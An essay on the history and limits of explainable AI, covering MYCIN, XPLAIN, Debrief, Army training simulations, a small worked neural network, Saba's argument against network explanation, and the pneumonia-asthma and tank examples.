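The rules lacked written reasons at least partly because experts had trouble giving them. Clancey's group found that physicians asked to justify rules they believed and followed "very often can't explain why the rules are correct". Others answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not describing steps they consciously went through. Clancey thought this was normal for experts. The link between tetracycline and stained teeth, for example, is the same for every child, so an experienced doctor does not need to think it through each time.

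This gives some support to the complaint that people hold machines to a double standard. Anyone who demands a justification for every rule in a program is asking for something many good doctors cannot give on request. Doctors still have an advantage, because they can look up the drug in a textbook or ask a colleague, whereas MYCIN had no textbook to consult.

Adding the missing reasons to the program is hard, partly because there is no natural place to stop. Clancey notes that a full explanation of the tetracycline rule soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. Most people are satisfied much earlier, when the explanation connects with something they already know, such as that people don't want black teeth.

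An explanation can satisfy users and still be wrong. Medical students learned to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis by imagining the bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have since discredited this explanation, although the sign is still useful. A program that stored the explanation would give users a false justification for a sound rule, and they would probably find it satisfying. Justifications therefore need checking as much as rules do.

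The builders also could not simply rewrite the rules so that MYCIN reasoned through every cause and effect. A bacterial infection follows a standard course: the organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and produces symptoms. Doctors often cannot observe the early steps and usually infer the organism's route from the diagnosis, so a program that had to establish the route first would ask questions that nobody could answer. Clancey concluded that causal knowledge is useful for checking and defending a diagnosis but often a poor guide to reaching one.

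If that is right, the trace of a good diagnostic program will usually leave out the justification, because the program reaches its answers by shortcuts, so the justification has to come from a source other than the trace.

Clancey tried this on a small scale, with a program that restated 40 of MYCIN's meningitis rules as steps in the course of an infection. For the alcoholism rule, it explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and also weakens the patient's defences. A larger system, NEOMYCIN, separated general strategies, such as pursuing unusual causes, from the medical facts they applied to. Building it required many hours of discussion with the people who wrote the original rules to work out what the rules were for.

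### How XPLAIN kept the reasons

William Swartout, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had the same problem with a program that advised doctors on the heart drug digitalis. Gorry, whose demand for explanations had influenced MYCIN's builders, had helped develop the program. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but a poisonous dose is only slightly larger than a helpful one, and some patients are more sensitive to the drug than others.

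In 1979 Swartout asked medical students and junior doctors to use the program and say their questions aloud. One asked, "Why do we want to make a temporary reduction?" Swartout had to explain himself that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The program could describe its procedure but had no information about the medical reason for it. The trials were informal, and Swartout did not analyse the results statistically, but they show that at least some users asked for justifications without prompting.

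When the program asked for the level of calcium in a patient's blood, the doctor could ask "why?" The program could answer that its main goal was to begin therapy, that this involved checking sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. This was accurate but did not explain what calcium does. Other explanations obscured the medical reasoning with bookkeeping details. The account of a thyroid check, for instance, listed several changes to the program's internal lists and reported that a "factor of reduction" was set to 0.67, but did not say plainly that the program would lower the dose.

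Programmers rely on medical principles to write a diagnostic or treatment program, but the program runs well even if those principles are not included in it. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

Swartout's solution was to have a second program write the advice program and keep a record of how it did so. This system, XPLAIN, began with two collections of knowledge. The "domain model" held facts, mostly about causes, of the kind that students learn from textbooks. The "domain principles" held general methods for using such facts. The part of XPLAIN that wrote the new program combined the two. For a patient with low potassium, it worked as follows:

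1. The main goal was to administer digitalis, and one part of this was to anticipate poisoning.
2. A domain principle covered that task. If some finding in a patient can cause a dangerous change, and too much of the drug can cause the same change, then the program should reduce the dose whenever the finding is present.
3. XPLAIN searched the domain model for findings that fitted. Low potassium makes parts of the heart more likely to set their own rhythm, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic and life-threatening heartbeat. Too much digitalis can do the same.
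4. XPLAIN replaced "finding" with "low potassium" and "drug" with "digitalis", and so produced a specific instruction: if the patient's potassium is low, reduce the dose of digitalis.

XPLAIN stored these steps in a "refinement structure". When the finished program prompted a doctor for the patient's potassium level and the doctor typed "why?", the system found the relevant step and translated its origins into English. The explanation was that low potassium and excess digitalis have the same effect on the heart, that low potassium may lead to fibrillation, and that the program would therefore lower the dose. When the program prompted for calcium next, the system gave a shorter answer that pointed out the similarity with potassium.

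XPLAIN used the facts about potassium and digitalis to write the instruction, so this justification is also an accurate account of where the instruction came from, rather than a reason made up afterwards.

The value of XPLAIN's justifications depended on its domain model. If somebody had entered a false causal relation, XPLAIN would have generated a bad instruction and justified it as fluently as a good one. But a cardiologist could recognise a false statement about potassium much more easily than a fault in an unexplained rule. The justification gave a reason for lowering the dose but not for the size of the reduction. XPLAIN prompted the developer for any numerical weights it needed.

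Writing down the reasons also exposed mistakes. The old program had treated thyroid problems and advanced age as factors that make patients more sensitive to digitalis. By the time Swartout described XPLAIN, the researchers thought that these factors instead tend to reduce kidney function, so the drug stays in the body longer. A trace of the old program would have shown the adjustment for these factors, but not that its medical basis was doubtful.

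### The cost of writing the reasons down

XPLAIN could justify a step only if somebody had first supplied the facts and principles behind it. MYCIN's builders needed experts to state what they did, but Swartout also needed them to explain why. Clancey had found that doctors often could not give these reasons.

Swartout conjectured that once a system contained enough knowledge to explain a program properly, having it write the program as well would not be much harder. The evidence was limited. XPLAIN had reproduced major parts of one program about one drug, and the 1981 version included only three of the factors that increase sensitivity to the drug.

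The successor project was called Explainable Expert Systems. In *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems* (1985), Neches, Swartout and Moore argued that the missing design knowledge also made expert systems hard to maintain, because changing a rule safely requires knowing what it is for. Swartout, Paris and Moore report in *Explanations in knowledge systems* that DARPA funded the project under its Strategic Computing Initiative.

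One of the resulting systems advised programmers on how to improve their code, for example by replacing one Lisp command with another. If the user asked why, it explained that the new command was more general and would make the program easier to maintain. If the user did not understand a definition, it could try again with examples. MYCIN could not have done this, because it had no record of what an earlier explanation was meant to achieve.

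The project's final report, Paris's *Explainable Expert Systems*, calls capturing the complete reasoning behind a system's design "a daunting task", so the researchers recorded only the parts that mattered most for explanations. They built several systems "of demonstration size", including prototypes for finding faults in computer networks and for assisting cardiologists in intensive care.

Premise 2 is therefore true of MYCIN if "reasons" means the steps by which the program reached its output. If "reasons" means grounds for believing the advice, the premise is true only of a few small systems whose builders recorded those grounds. Symbolic AI made such systems possible because people could read a rule and attach a reason to it, but the builders still had to supply the reason themselves.

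### Why MYCIN never entered routine use

Doctors never used MYCIN routinely to treat patients. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* reports that MYCIN's builders decided against introducing it in clinics because they expected doctors to find it unacceptable, "for mundane reasons quite separate from its excellent decision-making performance".

Most doctors seemed satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, they would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type in answers, many of them laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. When the machine was busy, it paused for a long time between questions, and a consultation could take 30 minutes or even an hour.

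MYCIN's builders also had trouble raising money to extend the program's knowledge, and two of their medical experts were leaving Stanford. They admit they had also lost enthusiasm, because they had found weaknesses in the program's design and preferred to work on them in new systems. From late 1978 they kept MYCIN only for demonstrations and student projects. Within five years new antibiotics had made much of its advice out of date, though it could still have shown accurately which rules led to each recommendation.

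Throughout the 1970s, MYCIN's builders believed that doctors rejected earlier computer advice mainly because it came without explanations. They acknowledge that they could not prove this without controlled studies in a working clinic, which MYCIN never reached. For its successor, ONCOCIN, which advised on chemotherapy, they began by studying how information moved through the clinic. Doctors at Stanford started using ONCOCIN on a limited scale in May 1981. It took them five to seven minutes per patient and replaced a form they would otherwise have filled in by hand.

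## Counterfactual explanation in military simulations

MYCIN explained its advice by printing its rules. In the early 1990s Lewis Johnson, at the University of Southern California, built Debrief, a program that explained a simulated fighter pilot's decisions without printing any rules. Debrief went back to the moment of a decision, changed the facts one at a time and noted which changes led to a different decision. Researchers call the result a counterfactual explanation because it shows which facts would have changed the output if they had been different.

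TacAir-Soar was a symbolic program that used IF-THEN rules to fly aircraft in battlefield simulations. The armed forces wanted such simulations for training and for evaluating tactics and weapons, so they had to know whether the computer pilots behaved as human pilots would. Johnson (1994), in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, points out that this is hard to judge by observation alone, because a pilot's behaviour depends on how it assesses the situation and on its changing goals. For instance, a pilot that turns away from an enemy aircraft could be retreating or making room for a missile shot.

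Like Clancey and Swartout, Johnson rejected rule traces because they were full of programming details and gave few reasons. Swartout's solution was to record the reasons while writing the program. This did not suit a simulated fighter pilot like TacAir-Soar, because researchers were still working out how to represent a pilot's knowledge and strategies, and the program had to perceive, plan and react in real time.

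### How Debrief tested a decision

Debrief worked in five steps:

1. During the mission, it stored each decision that its developers had marked as worth explaining, together with the facts that had changed since the last stored decision.
2. When a user asked about a decision, it rebuilt the situation from these records.
3. It ran the pilot's decision procedure again on a copy of that situation, disconnected from the simulator so that nothing it did could affect the simulated battle. This first run checked that the pilot would still make the same decision.
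4. It removed one fact and ran the procedure again. If the pilot now chose a different action, the fact had mattered. If the fact was an object with attributes of its own, such as another aircraft, Debrief tested those attributes in the same way.
5. It reported the facts that had mattered, along with actions the pilot might have taken in slightly different circumstances.

Debrief could discard most of what happened inside the simulated pilot because it could rerun its decisions. More than 6,000 rules fired in a typical TacAir-Soar run, but Debrief needed only several hundred records to rebuild the situations. The two numbers are not quite comparable, since one record could hold several facts and explaining the decisions afterwards created more records.

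In Johnson's example, the pilot is flying a patrol when an unknown aircraft, a "bogey", appears on its radar. An E2C, a plane that scans the airspace for the fighters, confirms that the bogey is hostile. The pilot closes in, destroys it with a missile and resumes the patrol. Debrief then prints a summary of the mission, and the user selects the line "I started using my weapons" and asks why.

The first rerun confirmed that the pilot would use its weapons in the recalled situation. Debrief then needed seven more reruns with altered facts, two to establish that the bogey mattered to the decision and five to identify which of its attributes did. The decision depended on the bogey being a known hostile and the main threat, on the pilot having chosen a path for the intercept, and on the rules of engagement, which set when a fighter may attack. Debrief also reported that the pilot might otherwise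 have flown towards the bogey to reduce the distance.

Debrief needed only seven reruns, despite the many facts in the situation, because Soar, the software on which Johnson's team built the pilot, learned from each run. After the first rerun, Soar stored a rule, called a chunk, that linked the decision to the facts it had depended on. If Debrief then removed an irrelevant fact, such as the amount of fuel, the chunk still applied, and Soar could determine without a rerun that the decision would stand. Debrief had to rerun the procedure only when it removed a fact that appeared in a chunk. It could also reuse the chunks when a user later asked about a similar decision.

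The user could then ask why the pilot believed that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. Debrief found the point at which the pilot had formed this belief and tested it in the same way. It reported that the bogey was known to be hostile, that the pilot had identified it electronically, and that the E2C had confirmed the identification.

These answers use terms a real pilot would use and mention no rules. However, they describe how the program reached its output without justifying it. A user who thought electronic identification was too unreliable to count could see that the pilot had relied on it, but Debrief could not give a reason for relying on it.

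### What the test could miss

Debrief could overlook a decision that depended on something being absent. If the pilot fires because no friendly aircraft is nearby, there is no fact to remove, and Johnson warns that Soar's chunks could not always capture such conditions. To remedy this, programmers had to store an explicit value such as "unknown" wherever information was missing, which works only if they anticipate what will be missing.

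Removing facts one at a time causes another problem, which Johnson does not discuss. Suppose that either electronic identification or the E2C's confirmation had been enough to permit an attack, and the pilot had both. If Debrief removed each fact separately, the decision would not change, and neither fact would seem to matter. To detect their effect, Debrief would have to remove both together, and the number of combinations to test grows very quickly with the number of facts.

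Johnson tried the explanations on fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve and reports that the explanations were extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour and building confidence in it. The pilots repeatedly wanted to question statements in the explanations, so Johnson added questions about beliefs. But the paper gives no figures and describes no comparison with pilots who didn't use Debrief, so it can't show whether the pilots' confidence rose only when the program's behaviour justified it.

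### Explanations from a separate program

Debrief ran inside the simulated pilot. In *Explaining Agent Behavior*, Taylor, Knudsen and Holt (2006) object that this tied Debrief too closely to one system and hindered the pilot's performance, though they don't say by how much. They built a separate program to explain TacAir-Soar from the outside, following an approach called reconstructive explanation.

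Michael Wick and William Thompson had developed that approach for expert systems. In the summary of *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992), they complain that existing explanations suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than its users. Their prototype, REX, therefore treated explanation as a separate problem. *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Díez, 2004) describes how REX filtered clues that the expert system supplied about its reasoning, searched a separate body of knowledge for concepts that would justify them, and put the result into English.

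The explanation could therefore differ from the reasoning. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, suggests that if a system's strategy is too complicated for a user, the explanation could substitute "a second more understandable approach". Wick compares this to human experts, who often cannot remember exactly how they solved a problem and fill the gaps from textbooks. Such an explanation may well teach better, but a loan officer who got one could check every step, find nothing wrong, and still know nothing about the mistake that led the system to refuse the loan.

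Researchers in symbolic AI recommended inventing explanations after the event, even for systems whose rules anyone could have printed, although critics sometimes treat such explanations as a failing peculiar to neural networks. Debrief also explained decisions afterwards, but it reran the pilot's own decision procedure each time, so the program's behaviour determined the answer. REX also required people to write a separate body of knowledge for its explanations, whereas Debrief learned most of what it needed from the reruns.

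Taylor and Knudsen's team tested their outside explainer on six software testers and six engineers who had programmed such agents. All twelve studied a description of a correct intercept, then watched recordings of three missions. In one, the simulated pilot did everything correctly. In another it chose the wrong missile, and in the third it began the intercept earlier than its rules of engagement allowed. Half of each group saw only what an ordinary simulation display shows, such as speed, altitude and weapons. The others also saw the pilot's goals and could ask for explanations.

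Most participants in both groups spotted errors that showed in the aircraft's behaviour. The groups differed when the pilot did the right thing, or nearly the right thing, for the wrong reasons. Such errors were sometimes invisible from outside, and most people with the fuller display detected errors much more consistently. This is some evidence for premise 1, since a tester who only watches the outcome can pass a faulty program, but it is weak. Only six people used each display, and no expert in air combat was available to take part. The fuller display also added the enemy's range and a list of mission milestones, so the explanations may not account for all of the difference.

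### Full Spectrum Command and "explainable AI"

The term "explainable AI" comes from *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004), which describes Full Spectrum Command, a training game that university researchers and a commercial games company made for the US Army. *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Core, Lane and colleagues, 2006), which Van Lent also co-wrote, credits the earlier paper with coining the term. Programs that explained themselves had by then existed for about thirty years.

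The player was a captain commanding about 120 computer-controlled soldiers in a town. The captain gave each platoon a task for each phase before a mission, and could watch the soldiers and send new orders during it. An after-action review followed, in which soldiers discuss what happened, why, and what they could have done better. Soldiers in a live exercise can question one another, and Van Lent's team wanted players to be able to question the computer-controlled soldiers too. One reason was that players who couldn't see how their orders led to the soldiers' behaviour might blame the AI for their own mistakes.

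Suppose the captain orders 2nd Platoon to clear a building. The program splits this order between one squad, which secures the area around the building, and the rest of the platoon, which assaults it. The program then divides the assault by floor, and squads clear one floor at a time. It divides each floor into rooms, which it assigns to teams of four, and sends each soldier in a team to a position from which the team can control the room.

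During the review, the player could replay the mission, pause it and click on one of these soldiers. A menu offered five questions, all about the platoon: its mission, the mission's status, its organisation, its number of soldiers and its remaining ammunition. A soldier in 2nd Platoon could say that the platoon was clearing a building in two steps, first securing the perimeter and then assaulting, but he could not say why he was standing in a particular corner.

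Earlier versions had answered questions about squads and four-man teams. The developers removed these answers partly to keep captains' attention on their platoons, and partly because the explanations revealed behaviour that did not follow Army doctrine. Experts had disagreed about how to interpret the doctrine, and the developers had been short of time. They had some justification for removing the explanations, since a training game shouldn't teach captains the wrong doctrine. But the soldiers still behaved the same way, and players could not detect the errors just by watching them.

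Full Spectrum Command looked up its answers in a log of events, which could run to tens of thousands of entries for one mission, rather than rerunning decisions as Debrief had. Like MYCIN, it therefore could not justify the knowledge it used. The program encoded the requirement that soldiers secure the perimeter before the assault, but van Lent and colleagues admit that it could not answer a captain who asked why.

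There is also no evidence that the explanations helped. When the Army Research Institute evaluated the game in 2003, 60 per cent of soldiers thought it had high training value and 18 per cent thought it had little or none. The results did not cover the explanations, which the developers were still planning to study separately.

### Why a soldier threw a grenade

The same group next built an explanation system that could connect to different simulations, including OneSAF, a larger Army simulation. In a sample conversation from Lane, Core and colleagues' *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*, a student questions individual soldiers in the simulation. An enemy fighter called Gligoric reports being unhurt at one point in the mission and killed in action at a later one. The student then turns to Private Evans, whose team was clearing a room in the post office, and goes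 back to an earlier point in the mission to find out whom Evans was shooting at.

Evans could not have explained why. *Design Recommendations to Support Automated Explanation and Tutoring*, by Gomboc, Solomon and colleagues, lists eighteen questions that the system could answer for one or both simulations, and none of them is a "why" question. Before a team enters a room in OneSAF, one soldier throws in a grenade to suppress enemy fire. OneSAF stored this as a fixed sequence of steps that did not include the grenade's purpose. The system could not suggest an alternative to the grenade either, because the simulation contained only the alternatives its designers had foreseen.

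Some of OneSAF's basic behaviours were even harder to explain because programmers had written them directly in Java. The explanation system could not tell a student why two particular soldiers went in first without interpreting that code. Although a patient programmer could have read it, Gomboc and colleagues discuss these behaviours under the heading of opacity, the usual complaint about neural networks.

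The records could also mislead. In one log from Full Spectrum Command, the program creates a task and updates it four times within two thousandths of a second. The program was filling in the details of one order, but a literal reading of the log suggests that a soldier kept changing his mind. For OneSAF, the researchers used the original plan to work out by hand which task a unit was performing. If the enemy forced the unit to withdraw, the system would still report the planned task.

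Core and colleagues conclude that Debrief and Full Spectrum Command were too closely tied to their own AI systems, and that their designers had not learned enough from work on expert systems. They prefer simulations that explicitly represent each action's goal, preconditions and effects, so that an explainer can import the reasons automatically. Where a simulation has none of this, somebody has to write the reasons separately and revise them whenever the behaviour changes, which is a long-standing problem with canned text.

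They also describe a simulated rifleman whose programmers forgot to make it check the rules of engagement before firing. A tester who can only watch must repeat the simulation until the rifleman happens to fire when the rules forbid it. Debrief's method would let the tester find out much more quickly whether the rules affected a single shot, without reading the program's code. The tester could take a shot that the rules allowed, remove the permission and run the decision again. If the rifleman still fires, the check is missing.

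These explanations came after simulated battles, when there was time for reruns and nobody could be hurt. An officer deciding whether to approve a real attack would need the explanation beforehand.

### The same test on a neural network

Debrief matters to the criticism because its test needs no readable rules. Soar did not allow a program to inspect its own rules, so Debrief found out which facts mattered by running the inference forwards several times with different facts. Saba requires an explanation to run the inference in reverse, and could reply that Debrief's method does not give a real explanation. But then Debrief, one of the best military examples for premise 2, could no longer be used to support it.

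A bank could do the same with its loan network. Suppose the single unit described earlier were the whole network, and the bank refused any application with a score above 0.3. The bank would refuse the applicant, whose score is 0.5. Without the missed payment, the score would be 0. With four years in the job instead of three, it would be 0.2. Either change would lead the bank to approve the loan. The bank can report both facts without looking at the weights, and the applicant can use them.

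Removing a fact has a less clear meaning for a neural network. Debrief could delete an attribute, but a network needs a number for every input, so someone has to choose a replacement. If the bank changes the repayment share from 0.45 to 0, the score falls to −0.4 and the share seems to have been decisive. If the bank changes it to 0.40, the score is 0.4, the refusal stands and the share seems not to matter. Both results are correct answers to different questions, so an explanation should state which replacement the bank used.

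Counterfactual explanations are much harder to give for images. The simulator supplied TacAir-Soar with radar information and the status of aircraft, so the program never had to find an aircraft in a photograph. A network that does so may start from a million pixels, none of which has a name such as "hostile" or "missed payment". Changing one pixel will rarely change the output, and a pilot could not use that information even when it did. Somebody first has to connect groups of pixels with things people recognise. Weld (2018) lists "vocabulary alignment", roughly the matching of a system's terms to its users', among the methods for making complex AI systems intelligible.

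Follow-up questions are hard to answer even when every input has a name. TacAir-Soar stored the pilot's belief that an attack was permitted as a named entry, separate from the decision to fire, so Debrief could explain why the pilot held that belief. A network trained only to produce a loan score has no labelled entry for "the burden is heavy". The bank can find out which inputs change the score, but if an applicant then asks why the repayments count as too high, the question is about a belief that nobody has located in the network.

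## Opacity in neural networks

Even a very small network can give the right answer without containing a unit that represents the idea behind that answer. The network below is an invented example rather than a trained network. It does the same job as MYCIN's Rule 009, which gave a certainty of 0.8 that an organism was *Neisseria* if it was gram-negative and a coccus (round).

### A network that replaces one rule

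Let x1 be 1 if the organism is gram-negative and 0 if it is not. Let x2 be 1 if it is a coccus and 0 if it is not. Between these inputs and the output are three "hidden" units, which turn any negative sum into zero:

```
h1 = max(0, x1 - x2)
h2 = max(0, x2 - x1)
h3 = max(0, x1 + x2)
output = 0.4*h3 - 0.4*h1 - 0.4*h2
```

For a gram-negative coccus, this is the complete trace:

```
x1 = 1, x2 = 1
h1 = max(0, 1 - 1) = 0
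h2 = max(0, 1 - 1) = 0
h3 = max(0, 1 + 1) = 2
output = 0.4*2 - 0.4*0 - 0.4*0 = 0.8
```

This trace is complete, and every number in it is correct. But it has two zeros and a 2 where MYCIN's trace would list a gram-negative organism, a round shape and evidence for *Neisseria*.

A reader might look for a hidden unit that is on when the organism has both properties and off otherwise. The other cases show that there isn't one:

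| Organism | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither gram-negative nor a coccus | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gram-negative only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coccus only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gram-negative and a coccus | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |

The unit h3 counts how many of the two facts hold, so it is also on when only one does. In that case, h1 or h2 also turns on and cancels it. When both facts hold, h1 and h2 are zero, so the trace does not show what they do.

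The network is also harder to correct. A specialist who thought the evidence justified only 0.6 could change one number in Rule 009. In the network, the specialist would have to change all three weights, which nobody could tell from the trace. The obvious change, lowering only the weight on h3 from 0.4 to 0.3, gives a gram-negative coccus 0.6 as intended, but it also gives an organism with only one of the properties −0.1 instead of 0.

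Large language models have billions of weights. A person doing one multiplication a second without stopping would need about 32 years to do a billion, and the model repeats its calculation for every word or part of a word it writes. A record of all these multiplications would be very long and still wouldn't help explain the output.

### Secrecy, lack of skill and size

Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons people call systems opaque in 2016. A company may keep its system secret, or a user may lack the skill to read it. A system may also be so large, and its calculations so unlike the concepts people think with, that even an expert with full access can't see why it gave an output.

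Only this last problem supports premise 3. A court can order a company to disclose how its system works, and a bank can hire someone who reads code. Symbolic systems can also be secret or hard to read. For example, most doctors could not have read Rule 009 in Lisp.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, suggests testing a model's transparency by asking whether a person could work through every calculation from the inputs and weights in a reasonable time. The three-unit network passes easily, yet someone could do all the sums and still not see the rule. Lipton therefore asks separately whether each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Even weights that seem meaningful can mislead. In a simple formula for flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the formula also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

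Large symbolic systems can also fail the first test. Lipton argues that an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network, and *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) warns that nobody can work through a very large number of simple rules in their head. Researchers who want readable models have to keep them small. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, limits the depth of decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of questions.

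Symbolic systems have an advantage when someone wants to understand a single case. Lipton notes that the path from a decision tree's first question to an answer can grow much more slowly than the tree itself. MYCIN had hundreds of rules, but a doctor who typed WHY had to read only one or two. In an ordinary neural network, nearly all the weights are used to compute every output, so there is no short path to read. The advantage shrinks when many rules bear on one case, as they did in TacAir-Soar.

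Any readable explanation of a large network must leave out most of the network. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, points out that people can take in only so much, so explanations lose more detail as models grow. Such a summary can still be useful, but it may leave out the part of the calculation that went wrong.

### The argument that networks lack symbols

Saba does not think size is the main problem. The argument in Communications of the ACM would apply to a network of any size:

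1. An explanation needs parts that mean something.
2. Parts have meaning only if it is possible to recover them from the whole they make up.
3. Once a network has combined its parts, nobody can recover them.

Saba gives the example of a unit with two inputs and an output of 0.87. Infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights produce 0.87, so one cannot tell from the output which combination produced it. By contrast, the symbolic expression "A and B" still contains "A" and "B".

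Saba credits the second and third steps to Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a 1988 paper about whether the mind works like a neural network. The paper compares two machines that can infer A from "A and B". One writes expressions on a tape, and whenever it has written an expression of the form "P and Q", it writes P. The other is a network in which a unit labelled "A and B" switches on a unit labelled "A". The first machine responds to the structure of the expression. In the second, the labels are only notes for human readers, and the network would work the same way with different labels or none. Likewise, h3 would work the same way whether a programmer called it "number of facts" or "*Neisseria*".

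This is a real difference between the machines, but the network can still be explained. Anyone who knew what the two units stood for could explain that the network had concluded A because it had already concluded "A and B". Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint is that the unit for "A and B" does not have a unit for "A" as one of its parts, not that units cannot stand for things.

A bank that has to explain a refusal has the inputs and the weights as well as the score, so the infinitely many ways to produce 0.87 are not much of an obstacle either. Symbolic programs need such records too. MYCIN could have reached the same certainty through many combinations of rules, and it could explain a conclusion only because it had stored the rules it used. Saba treats taking an expression apart as the same thing as tracing a conclusion back to its premises, but even with the tape machine, "A" alone does not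 show whether the machine started from "A and B" or "A and C".

The more serious difficulty is that the stored numbers may not mean anything to people. In a later essay, Communications of the ACM's *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, Saba objects that networks "disperse computation into low-level microfeatures". The three-unit network does this on a small scale, but a little algebra is enough to explain it. Together, h1 and h2 give the difference between the two inputs, and h3 gives their sum. The sum minus the difference is twice the smaller input, so:

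output = 0.8 × the smaller of x1 and x2

This proves that, for inputs of 0 and 1, the network gives 0.8 when both facts hold and 0 otherwise. It also shows that when the first fact is uncertain, with x1 at 0.5 and x2 at 1, the output is 0.4, as it would be in MYCIN. No hidden unit stands for "gram-negative and a coccus", yet the network has an explanation about as short as Rule 009. That refutes Saba's "ever", but not the more cautious Mind Matters version, because nobody can expect this algebra to give a one-line answer for a billion weights.

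Some networks with learned weights contain parts that people can interpret. The first layers of image networks typically respond to lines and curves, as *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* notes. Saba accepts that groups of hidden units usually represent some feature, such as a cat's whiskers. Researchers have since found more complex concepts in larger networks, though finding a concept does not prove that it produced a particular output.

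Saba also writes that nobody has answered Fodor and Pylyshyn, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several networks proposed as answers, while warning that it was generally unclear whether they succeeded. The dispute was about "systematicity", the fact that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". In the simulations in *Systematicity*, two common types of network generalised less well than people did, but a third type overcame the problem. These results have little bearing on premise 3, because a network could generalise perfectly and still be unreadable. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can implement a symbolic system. The rules of such a network could explain its outputs, even though it would be of little interest as a rival theory of the mind.

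In the later essay, Saba connects the two issues by arguing that a system that cannot explain arithmetic does not understand it, and so cannot generalise to new problems. Saba therefore predicted that language models would never be capable of planning or high-level reasoning. They can now do a great deal of both, though their weights are no easier to read. Either networks have the kind of understanding that Saba denied them, or they can generalise without it. Either way, Saba can no longer use a failure to generalise as evidence that explanation is impossible.

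Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, who also work in the symbolic tradition, draw a narrower conclusion in *Explaining Explaining*. They too hold that generative AI will remain unexplainable, but they accept this in translation software, in the control of a robot's arm, and even in X-ray analysis if a specialist who knows the system's weaknesses makes the decision. They object to such systems acting by themselves where mistakes are serious.

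Their own system uses symbolic reasoning for decisions and machine learning for perception and movement. In a demonstration, a simulated drone and ground vehicle search a flat for lost keys while on-screen panels show their reasoning, except for the parts that rely on machine learning. If the vehicle mistook a bottle opener for the keys, a user could read why it stopped searching and reported its find, but not why it misidentified the object. A symbolic reasoner therefore can't explain a network's mistakes, only what it does with the network's output.

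### The pneumonia study

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how American researchers in the mid-1990s tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. The researchers decided not to use their most accurate model on patients because it was a neural network.

The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On one set of patients, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On another set, the network's AUC was only about 0.02 higher.

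Another program in the project learned readable rules from the data. It was less accurate than the network, but one of its rules was the alarming claim that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true of the patients in the data because hospitals had usually sent people with both conditions straight to intensive care, where effective treatment made them less likely to die than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule and treated them as outpatients would have withheld the intensive care that lowered their risk.

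Caruana and colleagues are certain that the network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the network without the asthma patients, but they didn't know what else the network had learned. If pregnant women had also received extra care, for instance, the network might have rated pregnancy as a sign of low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had made the same mistake about asthma, but they could see the weight responsible and change it.

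Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. Researchers normally test a model on patient records kept out of its training, but here the patients in both sets had received the same kind of care. A network that rated asthma patients as low-risk would have done well on the test because intensive care had saved them. This challenges London's view that good test results can replace reasons. London could correctly reply that nobody had tested the network for its real task, deciding who should stay out of hospital, but a trial of that task could have exposed the mistake by letting patients die.

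An explanation of one patient's score would not have been enough either, unless that patient had asthma. The researchers needed to know how the network behaved in general. They could have learned a good deal about this without reading its weights, by using Debrief's method of changing one fact at a time. The data behind the smaller of the two accuracy gaps had 46 facts about each patient, such as age, asthma and blood pressure. The researchers could have checked each fact, or even all 1,035 pairs, but there are about 1.4 million combinations of five facts. They would still have needed a doctor to recognise which results were wrong.

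Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues reanalysed the records of those 14,199 patients. Their new model adds up a score for each fact about a patient and for ten pairs of facts. Doctors can view each score as a graph and redraw it if it is wrong. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, so it recovered most of the old network's lead. Like the network, it had learned that asthma lowers the risk, but it had also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain do, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s.

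In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana suggests that the old network had probably learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease. If so, the researchers' caution was justified. But the readable rules had not revealed these patterns, because the rule-learning program had a rule about asthma, partly by luck, and none about chest pain or heart disease.

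The new model is neither a neural network nor an expert system, so a hospital may be able to have both accurate predictions and reasons for them. Size is still a problem. Caruana and colleagues used the same method to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and the resulting model had more than 4,000 terms. They looked at its predictions for three patients instead of examining the whole model.

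### The tank story

In a more famous story about a network that learned the wrong thing, Army researchers train a network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs, and it correctly sorts even pictures it has never seen. Then it fails on a new batch. Somebody notices that the original photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

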